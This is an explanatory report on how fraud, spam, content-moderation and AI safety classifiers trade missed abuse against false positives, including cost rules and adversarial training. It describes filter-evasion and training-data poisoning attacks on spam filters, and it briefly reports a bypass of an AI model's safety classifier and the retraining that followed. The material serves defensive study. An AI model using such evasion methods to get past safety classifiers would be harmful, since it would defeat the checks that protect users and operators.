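# Adversarial robustness and false positives in fraud, spam, content moderation and AI safety classifiers

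## Scores, thresholds and rare offences

Banks, email providers, social platforms and AI companies rely on classifiers, programs that sort items into classes, to separate abuse from legitimate use. The item may be a card payment, an email, a post, a login attempt or a request to an AI model. People who commit fraud or send spam have good reason to study the classifier and change what they do until it lets them through. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which the classifier keeps working against them. Operators can usually make a classifier more robust, but doing so also harms people who have done nothing wrong, such as the customer whose card payment fails or the programmer whose harmless question an AI model refuses to answer.

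### From a score to an action

Most of these classifiers give each item a score, and a separate rule turns the score into an action. Radar, the payment company Stripe's fraud filter, is typical. It assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in under a tenth of a second, according to Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer's account from about 2023. It then gives the payment a score from 0 to 99. By default, a score of 65 or above means elevated risk and 75 or above means high risk, according to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*. Radar blocks high-risk payments and allows elevated-risk ones, though a shop can send the elevated-risk ones to a person for review or ask for proof that the payer owns the card.

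The threshold is the score at which the treatment changes. Where to set it is a business decision, and Stripe increasingly presents it that way. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* lets merchants choose between maximum protection, maximum revenue and a balance of the two, and their choice moves the thresholds.

Wherever the threshold lies, the system will make two kinds of error: false positives, where it treats a legitimate item as abusive, and false negatives, where it lets an abusive item through. These terms depend on which class counts as "positive", and usage varies. *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* (Bursztein, 2018) discusses how Google decides whether to give someone back a lost account and counts a successful recovery as positive, so a false positive there is a hacker who gets in. In this report, positive always means abusive.

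Four measures describe how well a classifier does:

- Recall is the share of abusive items that the system flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are abusive.
- The base rate is the share of all items that are abusive before any filtering.

Lowering the threshold flags more offending items and more legitimate ones, so recall and the false positive rate rise together. A system that flags every item has perfect recall and a false positive rate of 100%, and one that flags nothing scores zero on both. As the threshold falls, each equal gain in recall usually adds more false positives than the last. In an example with invented numbers, Bursztein suggests that cutting false negatives from 0.3% to 0.2% might raise false positives from 0.3% to 0.42%, while cutting false negatives further to 0.1% might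 raise false positives to 2%.

A now deprecated Stripe guide for companies that issue cards gave rough figures for a real product. Tuned to prevent fraud, the tool caught 25–30% of it, and 10–15% of the charges it flagged were fraudulent. Tuned to approve more payments, it caught 10–15% of fraud, and 25–30% of the charges it flagged were fraudulent. Moving an existing model's threshold trades missed fraud against false positives, but a better model or better data can reduce both at once.

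### The base rate

Suppose 1,000 of a million payments are fraudulent. This base rate of 0.1% is about what Stripe reported for online payments. Suppose also that the operator can choose between two thresholds.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.2% |
| Frauds caught | 900 | 700 |
| Frauds missed | 100 | 300 |
| Legitimate payments flagged | 9,990 | 1,998 |
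| Precision | 8.3% | 25.9% |

At the low threshold, the 1% false positive rate applies to 999,000 legitimate payments, while the 90% detection rate applies to only 1,000 fraudulent ones. The classifier therefore flags about 11 legitimate payments for each fraud it catches. The ratio is worse for the payments that only the low threshold flags. Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches 200 more frauds but flags 7,992 more legitimate payments, or about 40 for each extra fraud.

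Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a system that approved every payment would be right 99.9% of the time, more often than in either column of the table. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, note that ordinary learning methods that minimise the number of errors tend to treat every case as legitimate when offences are rare. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, that is often the right choice.

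By Stripe's own figures, Radar wrongly blocked 0.1% of legitimate payments, a tenth of the rate in the first column. In a million payments with 1,000 frauds, that is still 999 legitimate payments blocked. Even if Radar had caught all 1,000 frauds, only about half of the payments it blocked would have been fraudulent.

Base rates also differ within one business. The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank counted 17.06 million fraudulent payments among 111.05 billion made in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area, or 0.015%, in the EBA's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025). The rate was 0.068% for remote payments, mostly online, and 0.003% for payments made in person. A classifier with 70% recall and a 0.2% false positive rate would have a precision of about 19% on the remote payments and about 1% on the others. The classifier would be no worse in the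 shop; there is simply less fraud there to find. (The official figures cover payments that went through, so the base rate among attempted payments is presumably higher.)

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a more extreme case, a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from break-ins. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, which still sounds low, about 2% would be real. His inputs were assumptions, but the conclusion does not depend much on them. When offences are this rare, the false positive rate limits the detector's usefulness far more than recall does. He also expected the person on duty to learn to ignore the alarms, which would make even high recall of little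 use.

### What each error costs

Whether 40 bothered customers are too many for one fraud depends on what each error costs. Write C_FP for the cost of a false positive, C_FN for the cost of a false negative, and p for the probability that a given item is abusive. If the operator acts against the item, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it lets the item through, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

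(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Elkan (2001) gave the rule its standard form in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. If a false positive costs 10 and a false negative costs 190, the operator should act whenever the probability of abuse is above 10/200, or 5%. At that threshold, 19 of every 20 people the operator acts against are innocent. Elkan notes that it can therefore be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

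With these costs, the high threshold is cheaper in the example above. Its 300 missed frauds and 1,998 false alarms cost 76,980 in total, while the low threshold's errors cost 118,900. This fits the rule, since only 2.4% of the extra payments flagged at the low threshold are fraudulent, well under 5%. The low threshold becomes cheaper once a missed fraud costs more than about 40 times as much as a false alarm.

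A false positive can do more harm than a missed offence. Gmail's users would rather delete some spam themselves than lose an important message, so Google, according to Bursztein in 2018, tuned the filter to misclassify 0.05% of good mail and let through 0.1% of spam.

Costs also vary from item to item. Elkan gave the example of a bank that earns 2% on a good payment and loses the full amount of a fraudulent one. Refusing an honest customer loses the bank $20 in goodwill, and refusing a thief gains it $20. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%.

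Amazon uses a rule of this kind in production to decide which orders to pass and which to send to a human investigator. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026) describe the system in *FraudFox*. Its formula includes the profit margin, the investigator's time and a "cost of friction", meaning the future business (or the coupon) that it costs Amazon to investigate an honest customer. They reject the simpler method of multiplying price by probability of fraud, because it would send almost every expensive order to an investigator and delay honest buyers. If the margin is 10% and each missed fraud loses 90% of the price, the highest probability of fraud at which their formula passes an order falls as the price rises, but never below 10%.

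The formula is only as reliable as the numbers entered into it. The operator estimates the costs, which need not be monetary, as Elkan points out. A bank that turns down an honest applicant loses a customer, and the applicant may be left without an account, but the formula does not require the bank to count the applicant's loss.

The probabilities can also be wrong, since many classifiers rank items well but estimate probabilities poorly. Ling and Sheng instead skip the formula, test thresholds on past data and choose the one with the lowest total cost, which requires only that the ranking be right. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), a study of bank-account fraud, cites evidence that the link between costs and the best threshold does not always hold in practice, so it also tests cost ratios five times higher and five times lower. *Decision-Aware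 Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same formula to computer-security alerts, using probabilities calibrated to match observed frequencies. It adds a safety rule that sends very uncertain alerts to an analyst even when they fall slightly below the threshold.

Stripe describes its older risk score as the probability of a fraud dispute or warning. If the score is taken literally, blocking payments at 75 would suit a shop that loses three times as much by refusing a good customer as by accepting a fraudulent payment. That seems unlikely for most shops, so the score is probably better read as a ranking.

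### Three things called a false positive

The cost rule shows that the term "false positive" is ambiguous, because systems block some innocent people deliberately. The clearest examples come from Anthropic, which released the AI model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safety classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers and block some.

Sometimes a classifier flags content that the operator means to allow. Anthropic does not intend to block debugging or the analysis of security logs, so a classifier that flags routine debugging as an attack has made a mistake by Anthropic's own standard.

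In other cases the system applies the rule correctly, but the rule is too broad. Penetration testers break into computer systems with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Their requests can look just like a criminal's. Anthropic says in its account of the safeguards that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The company has no good way to check that, so it expects to block such work for now, and a classifier that blocks a legitimate tester is working as designed.

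An operator may also choose to block requests knowing that they are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. The company sets the classifiers to trigger on requests "that we know are likely benign" so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In the cost rule, this corresponds to a very high C_FN. If letting a harmful request through is 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold falls to 0.1%.

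All three are false positives as defined above, and the user may not be able to tell them apart, but their remedies differ. Better training data should reduce plain mistakes, but it does little for the penetration tester, who needs a narrower rule or a way to prove authorisation. An operator can shrink a safety margin by accepting more risk or by learning to separate benign from harmful requests more precisely. In August 2026, Anthropic adjusted its biology classifier so that far fewer benign requests trigger it, but kept a margin that still covers requests that are very likely benign. Anthropic attributes most blocks of debugging and other clearly benign work to the safety margin, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many are mistakes and how many are policy.

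### Friction and hardening

Friction is any burden that a defence puts on legitimate users. A block is the severe form. Milder forms include a delay while someone investigates, a request for a code sent to a phone, and a weaker service. For example, when the classifiers flag a request to Fable 5, an older and less capable model answers it.

A milder response does less harm to an honest customer flagged by mistake, so an operator can set a lower threshold for it and check many people while blocking few. If an extra check does a tenth as much harm to an honest customer as a refusal, and stops fraud just as well, the threshold in the earlier example drops from 5% to about 0.5%.

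Hardening is any change meant to keep a classifier working against people who adapt to it. The simplest form is a lower threshold. Stripe offers merchants a control that blocks more payments while their business is under attack and fewer afterwards. This is sound up to a point. Ling and Sheng observe that doubling the share of abusive items has the same effect on the best decision as doubling the loss from missing one.

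Operators can also train the classifier against evasion. Fraudsters' orders tend to fall just below the threshold at which Amazon investigates, and FraudFox gives extra weight to past orders near that threshold when it updates. Anthropic retrained a Fable 5 classifier after researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass it. The new version blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

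Another approach is to rely on features that are hard to fake. A thief can type any name into a form but has less control over how many cards have already been used from the same internet address. Such signals also flag innocent people, and Stripe's engineer concedes that there may be legitimate reasons for many cards to be used from one address.

Step-up checks are extra checks only for users with suspicious scores. For example, Stripe can use 3-D Secure for medium-risk payments, where the customer's bank confirms the payer's identity. The customer usually doesn't have to do anything, but the bank may ask for further proof if it notices something unusual.

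An operator can deny attackers feedback by hiding its rules, its scores and its reasons for a block, but then honest users cannot find out what went wrong either. Gmail is somewhat more open, with a banner on each spam message that explains in simple terms why the filter put it in the spam folder.

The remaining form is proof of identity, where people who show who they are and what they do get looser safeguards. Anthropic also released the model underlying Fable 5 as Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that at launch went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Everyone else got Fable 5, which has a wide safety margin.

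## Why resisting an adapting attacker costs legitimate users

Hardening a classifier harms some legitimate users because attackers can imitate them. Suppose a classifier gives every user a score from 0 to 100. Legitimate users' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 70, and attackers' scores range from 60 to 100. If the operator flags everyone who scores 60 or above, it catches every attacker but also flags the 14.3% of legitimate users who score between 60 and 70.

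Now suppose attackers work out what the classifier looks for, and each can lower their score by 10 points. An attacker who would have scored 65 now scores 55 and gets through. To catch every attacker again, the operator has to lower the threshold to 50, which flags 28.6% of legitimate users. The newly flagged users have not changed their behaviour. They are flagged because some attackers now score in the same range as they do.

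The operator could also leave the threshold at 60 and miss the quarter of attackers who started between 60 and 70. If 1,000 users in a million are attackers, that lets 250 through. Lowering the threshold to 50 catches those 250 but flags about 142,700 more legitimate users, or roughly 570 for each extra attacker caught. By the cost rule, this is worth doing only if missing an attacker is at least 570 times as bad as flagging a legitimate user. So when attackers adapt, the operator will miss more attackers or flag more legitimate users, and will often do best to accept some of both.

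How far the threshold has to move depends on the price of disguise. If getting through is worth v to an attacker and each point off the score costs k, the attacker will pay for at most v/k points. Catching everyone then means a false positive rate of

(10 + v/k) / 70.

If getting through is worth $20 to attackers and lowering their score by a point costs $2, they take off 10 points and the false positive rate is 28.6%. If a point costs $10, they take off 2, so the operator can raise the threshold to 58 and the false positive rate falls to 17.1%. Anything that makes faking more expensive therefore reduces the number of legitimate users flagged, even if it never catches an attacker.

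### Classification as a game

Researchers have studied this contest as a game since at least 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues published *Adversarial Classification*. In their model, the spammer knows the filter and makes the changes that will get a message through with the least effort. The filter's designer predicts those changes and adjusts the filter to account for them.

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) describe the contest between a classifier and an adapting attacker as a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. They consider that a poor fit for decisions such as university admission, because the university and a good student both gain when the student gets in. In their example, a school learns that children from homes with many books do well, and starts to count books. Parents can then fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

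In the model, an institution publishes a rule for accepting people. Before the institution applies the rule, people can change their features at a cost that both sides know. They choose the lowest-cost change that gets them accepted, and make it only if acceptance is worth more to them than that cost. The institution wants its decisions to be correct for people's original features.

Whether the institution can efficiently find a good rule depends on the form of the costs. Hardt and colleagues call a cost separable if moving from x to y costs max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)), roughly the price of where you end up minus the value of where you started. Buying books works like this. With separable costs, the institution can efficiently find a near-optimal rule, which is a threshold raised by the amount that people are willing to spend. The worked example above is a simple case. For costs in general, even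 getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient way to do it.

They tested the approach on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian website, half of them spam. They assumed that spammers would lose money by dropping a web link or phone number but could easily change the number of words. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and these assumptions were wrong. However, the accuracy figures don't show how many honest reviewers the classifier would flag.

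Later work has questioned most of the assumptions. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) argues that separable costs require moving between any two points to be free in at least one direction, which seems unrealistic. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), people estimate the rule from data instead of knowing it exactly. But the basic set-up has lasted, and *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) still presents the game with fully rational players as the standard model.

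### What qualified people pay

In the game that Hardt and colleagues describe, accepting an honest applicant who had to buy books to get in counts as a success, because the institution made the right decision. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) also counts what the applicant spent. It defines the social burden of a rule as the least that a qualified person would have to spend to be accepted, averaged over qualified people. The average includes those who would need to spend something but decide not to.

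In the worked example, the burden on a legitimate user is the number of points they would have to take off their score to avoid being flagged. At a threshold of 60, a user who scores 68 would have to take off 8 points, but most would not have to do anything, and the average over all legitimate users is 0.7 points. At a threshold of 50, the average is 2.9 points. Lowering the threshold doubles the false positive rate but roughly quadruples the average burden, because users who were already flagged now have to take off 10 more points.

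Milli and colleagues assume that the effort a change takes depends only on how likely the person looks to be qualified before and after it. Looking less qualified takes no effort, and looking more qualified takes more effort the bigger the improvement. Under this assumption, every rule is equivalent to a threshold on the likelihood of being qualified. The most accurate threshold is 0.5 without gaming but usually higher with it, because some unqualified people just below the threshold will make the effort to cross it. They prove that any threshold that is more accurate than 0.5 under gaming also puts a higher burden on qualified people, and that the most accurate threshold has the highest burden of any worth considering.

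They recommend a compromise in many cases. An organisation that hands out disaster aid, for example, loses scarce money to people who game its rule, but the people who most need the aid may be least able to meet a stricter one. They also suggest raising a threshold gradually, since people take time to learn how a rule works. Romance novelists, for instance, used private chat groups to swap tips on gaming Amazon's recommendations.

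The burden can also fall unevenly. If qualified members of one group tend to look less qualified on paper, or find the same improvement harder to make, a stricter threshold widens the gap in burden between the groups. Milli and colleagues illustrate this with 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so they would tend to need larger increases to meet a higher loan threshold. The researchers made an assumption about how hard it is to raise a score by a point, so the data support the direction of this effect much better than its size.

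I think the theorem is easy to over-read, for two reasons.

The analysis holds the evidence fixed, so it covers what happens when an institution moves a threshold but not when it learns something new about people. The cost assumption also implies that all ways of looking equally trustworthy cost the same, for honest and dishonest people alike. This is usually false in fraud, where a customer of five years already has an old account but a thief has to buy or steal one.

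### Accuracy and robustness

Research on image recognition reached a similar conclusion. In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which one feature is usually right and hard to alter, while many others are each weakly predictive and easy to alter. A classifier that combines the weak features is almost perfect until someone attacks it, while one that ignores them resists the attack but makes more mistakes when there is none. In the same year, Zhang and colleagues published TRADES, a training method with a setting for how much ordinary accuracy to give up for robustness.

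Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that the trade-off need not apply to real images. In the usual test collections, pictures of different things are further apart than the attacks can move them, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust. They blamed the loss of accuracy on the training methods. Similarly, if attackers' scores in the worked example started at 80 instead of 60, attackers could lower them by 10 points and still score above every legitimate user, so hardening would add no false positives. Such a gap is probably less common in fraud than in image recognition, since thieves try to look like customers from the start.

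### Measured costs in fraud detection

The usual way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training. Developers search for changes that would get abusive items past the current classifier, add the altered items to the training data, retrain, and repeat. Several groups have tried this for fraud detection, and the loss in performance when nobody is attacking ranges from almost nothing to more than a third.

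Feedzai, a fraud detection company, tested adversarial training on about 34 million online card payments. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) asked fraud experts how hard different disguises are and put the answers on a scale where using every disguise at once is rated 100. Disguising the network connection was rated 3, faking a location 4, and switching to a different stolen card 49. The researchers' program then looked for the changes that lowered a payment's fraud score most without exceeding a given total difficulty.

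Before adversarial training, the classifier caught 58% of fraud at a false positive rate of 1%. Moderate attacks reduced its performance by about 30%, and the most aggressive ones left it no better than guessing. Adversarial training prevented these drops, but the classifiers trained this way did 4–7% worse on undisguised payments.

Melo and colleagues measured the average share of fraud caught across false positive rates from 0 to 1%, which was 42% for the original classifier. A 7% loss would lower that to about 39%. If the operator flags the same number of legitimate customers as before, it misses about three more frauds in every hundred. To catch those three, it would have to flag more legitimate customers, and the paper does not give the number.

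On the Chinese shopping site Taobao, making a fraud detector robust barely reduced its performance when it wasn't under attack. Some sellers there pay for fake purchases to push their products up the rankings, and the fake buyers can browse other products first to look more natural. Guo, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Securing the Deep Fraud Detector in Large-Scale E-Commerce Platform*, found that adding up to 30 browsing actions could cut the deployed detector's average precision (its precision averaged over all levels of recall) from 0.892 to 0.238. After adversarial training, the same attack reduced it only to 0.875, and without an attack it was 0.890. Taobao adopted the method in November 2018.

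A plausible reason is that the attackers could alter only part of the evidence, because the detector also used signals that browsing does not affect, such as a buyer's links to past suspicious sales.

The accuracy a classifier loses by becoming robust depends largely on how much of the useful information attackers can fake. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) removed every feature they thought an attacker could change, which makes evasion impossible under their assumptions, and measured the remaining accuracy. It fell from 77.5% to 77.3% for detecting automated Twitter accounts and from 75.5% to 68.5% for detecting payment fraud. For predicting loan defaults, it fell from 68.0% to 55.6%, not far above the 50.1% that guessing would achieve. Attackers could change 28 of the 33 features in the loan data, so the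 classifier had little left to rely on.

How much accuracy a defender loses also depends on how realistic its assumptions about the attacker are. Kireev and colleagues first trained classifiers against attackers who would spend up to a fixed amount on any item, whatever it was worth. When that amount was $30 per payment, accuracy fell so far that dropping the features attackers could fake would have worked better. They did better when they matched the assumed budget to what the attacker stood to gain. On the loan data, a classifier trained only against attackers seeking a profit of at least $1 million cut the success rate of attacks by 40% without losing accuracy.

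In *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), working with the Chinese payments company Ant Group, found that a six-month-old account costs a fraudster about $42 and a new one about $21, so faking even a simple feature like account age costs money. Their system, GAMER, contains two classifiers. One uses every feature, and the other leaves out features at random, with a higher chance of leaving out those that are cheap to fake. If the two outputs for a payment differ by an unusual amount, GAMER treats the payment as disguised and generally uses the second classifier's output.

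On a public payment dataset with no attack, GAMER's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 3.45% lower than an undefended classifier's. Four standard methods of adversarial training lowered F1 by 27–37%, much more than the loss at Feedzai, though the measures differ. The standard methods come from image recognition and prepare a classifier for an attacker who can change every feature slightly. Few fraudsters work like that, and preparing for attacks that nobody would carry out still reduces accuracy.

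Tan and colleagues also give a toy example that separates false positives from missed fraud. A fraudster can pay to falsify one feature, and the detector has other evidence that is almost as good. Adversarial training moves the threshold on that feature, which raises the false positive rate from 20.7% to 21.5% and reduces the share of fraud missed from 37.6% to 36.8%. Using the feature only some of the time works much better, reducing missed fraud to 25.0% while raising the false positive rate to just 20.9%.

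| Study | Data | Assumed attacker | Cost when nobody attacks | False positive rate at a fixed threshold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Melo and colleagues | 34 million online card payments | Buys disguises within a budget | 4–7% of average recall at false positive rates up to 1% | Only before hardening |
| Guo and colleagues | Purchases on Taobao | Adds browsing actions | Average precision falls from 0.892 to 0.890 | No |
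| Kireev and colleagues | Twitter accounts, payments, loans | Changes any fakeable feature | 0.2, 7.0 and 12.4 points of accuracy if all such features go | No |
| Tan and colleagues | Public payment data | Pays to falsify features | 3.45% of F1 for GAMER, 27–37% for standard methods | Only in the toy example |

None of these studies reports how many more legitimate customers a hardened classifier would flag at the threshold a real business uses. This is a serious gap, because a lower F1 score or accuracy can come from either missed fraud or false positives, and small changes in the false positive rate matter a lot when fraud is rare. The payment company that supplied data to Tan and colleagues handles about 110,000 payments a day in the business they studied, 200 to 300 of them fraudulent. If hardening raised the false positive rate by a tenth of a percentage point, the company would flag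 about 110 more legitimate payments a day, equal to 37–55% of the number of fraudulent ones.

Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, warn that a defence may reduce accuracy for no benefit if the threat it guards against is absent. They add that adversarial training against one kind of attack typically gives no guarantee against others. An operator may therefore accept lower accuracy every day and still be unprepared for a different kind of attack.

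### Monotonic classifiers

Another approach restricts the form of the classifier so that certain disguises cannot work. In a monotonic classifier, increasing a feature can never lower the abuse score. Attackers who can only add things therefore cannot lower their score, so developers do not have to predict what they will add. This suits malware detection, because malware authors can easily pad a program with harmless material but cannot remove the part that does the damage. Microsoft has used monotonic models in its Defender antivirus software.

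The drawback is that the classifier can no longer treat a higher value of a feature as evidence that a user is legitimate. In the Taobao data, 66.8% of fraudulent buyers had no recorded browsing or similar activity in the month before the purchase, compared with 3.9% of legitimate ones. A rule that flagged every buyer without activity would catch two thirds of the fraud at a false positive rate of 3.9%. A classifier that was monotonic in browsing activity could not use this pattern, because it would have to give buyers with no activity the lowest fraud scores, other things being equal.

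However, the pattern is only useful until attackers notice it. Guo and colleagues added up to 30 actions to fraudulent purchases that had no activity. Of the purchases the original detector had caught, 97.8% got past it under their strongest attack. A monotonic classifier never uses this evidence. Whether that is wise depends on how soon fraudsters would have learned to fake activity.

### When both errors can fall

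When a classifier already makes the best possible use of a fixed set of evidence, it can catch more attackers only by flagging more legitimate users. If attackers can copy legitimate users in everything the classifier sees, no rule can tell the two groups apart, and catching 90% of the attackers means flagging 90% of legitimate users. More generally, recall minus the false positive rate can never exceed the total variation distance between the two groups, which ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. Successful disguise reduces this distance, and changing the classifier's threshold cannot increase it.

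New information can reduce both errors at once. In the worked example, where attackers can take 10 points off their scores, suppose the operator also learns how old each account is. Among legitimate users who score above 50, 90% have accounts more than a year old, compared with only 5% of attackers. If the operator flags only people who score above 50 and whose accounts are no more than a year old, the false positive rate is 2.9% and the operator misses 5% of attackers. With the score alone and a threshold of 60, these rates were 14.3% and 25%, so both fall by about 80%.

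This works because most legitimate users already have what the operator is looking for, few attackers do, and the score did not already include that information. It stops working if attackers can get old accounts cheaply. At the prices Tan and colleagues report, six months of age adds about $21 to the price of an account, which will not deter a thief who expects to make hundreds. The remaining false positives also fall on newcomers, since everyone in the 2.9% has a newer account, and a legitimate user can do little about that except wait.

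Both errors can also fall if the existing classifier was making poor use of its evidence, as often happens after attackers change their methods. In January 2023, a wave of attacks doubled the loss rate at the company that worked with Tan and colleagues. In a test on two months of payments that included the attacks, GAMER raised the F1 score of one type of classifier from 0.534 to 0.666 using the same features. A higher F1 score does not prove that both errors fell, but the result shows that a classifier's performance before an attack can be a poor guide to how much hardening will harm legitimate users during one.

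A third possibility is that hardening deters attackers. Tan and colleagues report that GAMER raised fraudsters' estimated costs by about 20% and that daily attempts fell by 10–20%. Fewer attacks lower the base rate of fraud, so the operator can raise its threshold slightly and flag fewer legitimate customers. But data from regulators indicated that the attackers had moved to other payment platforms, so this company's customers may have benefited partly because other companies' customers were attacked instead.

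Asking for more information can burden the people who must provide it. Milli and colleagues give the example of a university that requires standardised tests, which can cost applicants hundreds of dollars. If the scores improve its decisions only a little, the university may do better to stop asking for them. Similarly, a bank that asks every customer for another document may wrongly flag fewer legitimate customers and miss less fraud, but still leave its legitimate customers worse off.

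## Email filters: from judging words to judging senders

Early spam filters judged a message mostly by its words, which spammers can easily change. Email providers now put much more weight on who sent it. A sender's identity and past behaviour are harder to fake, but honest senders have to do some work to establish them, and some have their mail filtered out because of what other senders have done.

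### Scoring words

In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham describes spending six months writing rules to recognise the spam in his own mail. Looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam, with a false positive rate of 1.2%. But the last few percent were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more real mail. He then switched to a Bayesian filter, which learns from past mail how strongly each word indicates spam.

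His filter started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones. It gave each word a score, an estimate of the probability that a message containing it is spam:

score = (b / B) / (b / B + 2g / G)

Here b is the number of times the word appears in B spam messages, and g is the number of times it appears in G good ones. Graham kept every score between 0.01 and 0.99. For a new message, the filter took the fifteen words with scores furthest from 0.5 and combined them, treating each as independent evidence:

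P(spam) = (p₁ × … × p₁₅) / (p₁ × … × p₁₅ + (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − p₁₅))

In one of Graham's real emails, "color" scored 0.92, because spammers often used coloured text, and "California" scored 0.84. Those two words alone would make the probability of spam 98%. The email also contained "continuation" and "describe", which scored 0.01 each, and including them lowers the probability to 0.6%.

Graham put the 2 in the first formula to reduce false positives. He counted every appearance of a word in good mail twice, so a word equally common in spam and good mail scores 0.33 instead of a neutral 0.5. A word has to be twice as common in spam as in good mail to score 0.5.

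Graham did this because he thought that, for most people, missing a real message is about ten times as bad as receiving a spam. People can delete a spam in a second, but they may not see a real message that lands in the spam folder. He added that false positives become more dangerous as filters improve, since people stop checking what a good filter has caught.

The filter treated a message as spam if its estimated probability of being spam was above 0.9. By the cost rule, that threshold suits someone who minds losing a legitimate message nine times as much as receiving a spam, which is close to Graham's own estimate. In practice the exact threshold hardly mattered, because few messages scored near the middle.

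Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 on his own mail and blocked no real messages. *Better Bayesian Filtering* later reported that it caught 99.5% of spam with a false positive rate under 0.03%. A Bayesian filter from 1998 had caught 92% with a false positive rate of 1.16%. Graham's filter probably did better partly because he trained it on one person's mail. He got a lot of real email about the programming language Lisp and no spam that mentioned it, so the word "Lisp" was strong evidence that a message was real. A provider that trains one filter for millions of people loses most of that benefit.

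### Innocent words and poisoned training data

Innocent words that help a real email get past a filter can also help spam get through. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many words this takes. They trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users and set both to a false positive rate of 10%, though some of that was labelling error, since people disagree about what spam is. A spammer with no access to the filter could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer. A spammer who could send test messages and see which got through needed about 30.

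Lowd and Meek also briefly tried a false positive rate of 5%, and the filters became easier to fool. This may be because the threshold was higher, so blocked spam scored closer to it and needed fewer innocent words to fall below it.

The only effective remedy they found was to retrain the filter often. Before retraining, the strongest attack got 87% of previously blocked spam past one filter and more than 99% past the other. After retraining on disguised messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. The experiment was preliminary, and the remedy depends on retraining faster than spammers can find new words.

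Retraining works because a word that spammers overuse stops counting as a sign of real mail. Real messages that contain the word then become more likely to be marked as spam, and an attacker can cause this deliberately. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviewed an early test in which doctored spam in the training data cut a filter's precision from 84% to 67%.

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The attacker sends emails full of ordinary words. When the filter's owner correctly labels them as spam and retrains the filter, it starts to treat those words as signs of spam. When these emails made up 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of real mail. The emails were very long, so they made up far more than 1%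 of the words. With that many errors, the owner is better off turning the filter off, which lets the attacker's spam through.

An attacker can also target a single message. Nelson and colleagues describe a company that wants to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid. It sends the customer spam that mentions the rival's name, products and staff, so that the filter later blocks the bid. In tests on 20 messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message changed how the filter classified that message 60% of the time.

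They tried two defences. The first measured each message's effect on the filter before using it for training. In a small test, this caught every email from the broad attack without rejecting any ordinary spam, but it could not identify emails from the targeted attack, whose effect appears only when the target message arrives. The second adjusted the filter's thresholds as scores shifted. This kept real mail out of the spam folder but classified almost all spam as "unsure", so the filter was no longer much use.

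In these attacks, the attacker is trying to cause false positives. An operator who retrains on hostile mail therefore has to watch for sudden rises in blocked legitimate mail as well as in missed spam.

### Checking who sent it

Spammers can rewrite a message as often as they like, but they need time to build a good record for a domain or server. *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Neil Kumaran, Google, 2022) lists the main signals that Gmail uses: the sender's internet address and domain, whether bulk senders have authenticated their mail, and how users respond to it, such as by marking it as spam.

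A reputation is only useful if other people cannot borrow it, and email originally let anyone write any address in the From line. Three standards deal with this:

- **SPF:** The owner of a domain, such as example.com, publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- **DKIM:** The sender adds a digital signature to each message, and the receiving server uses it to verify that the domain's owner really sent the message.
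- **DMARC:** The owner publishes instructions for handling mail that fails these checks. To pass, a message needs a valid SPF or DKIM result for the same domain that appears in the From line.

A message that passes DMARC was authorised by the domain in its From line, but it may still be unwanted. A spammer can register a domain and pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC, but complaints about mail from that domain will then count against its later messages.

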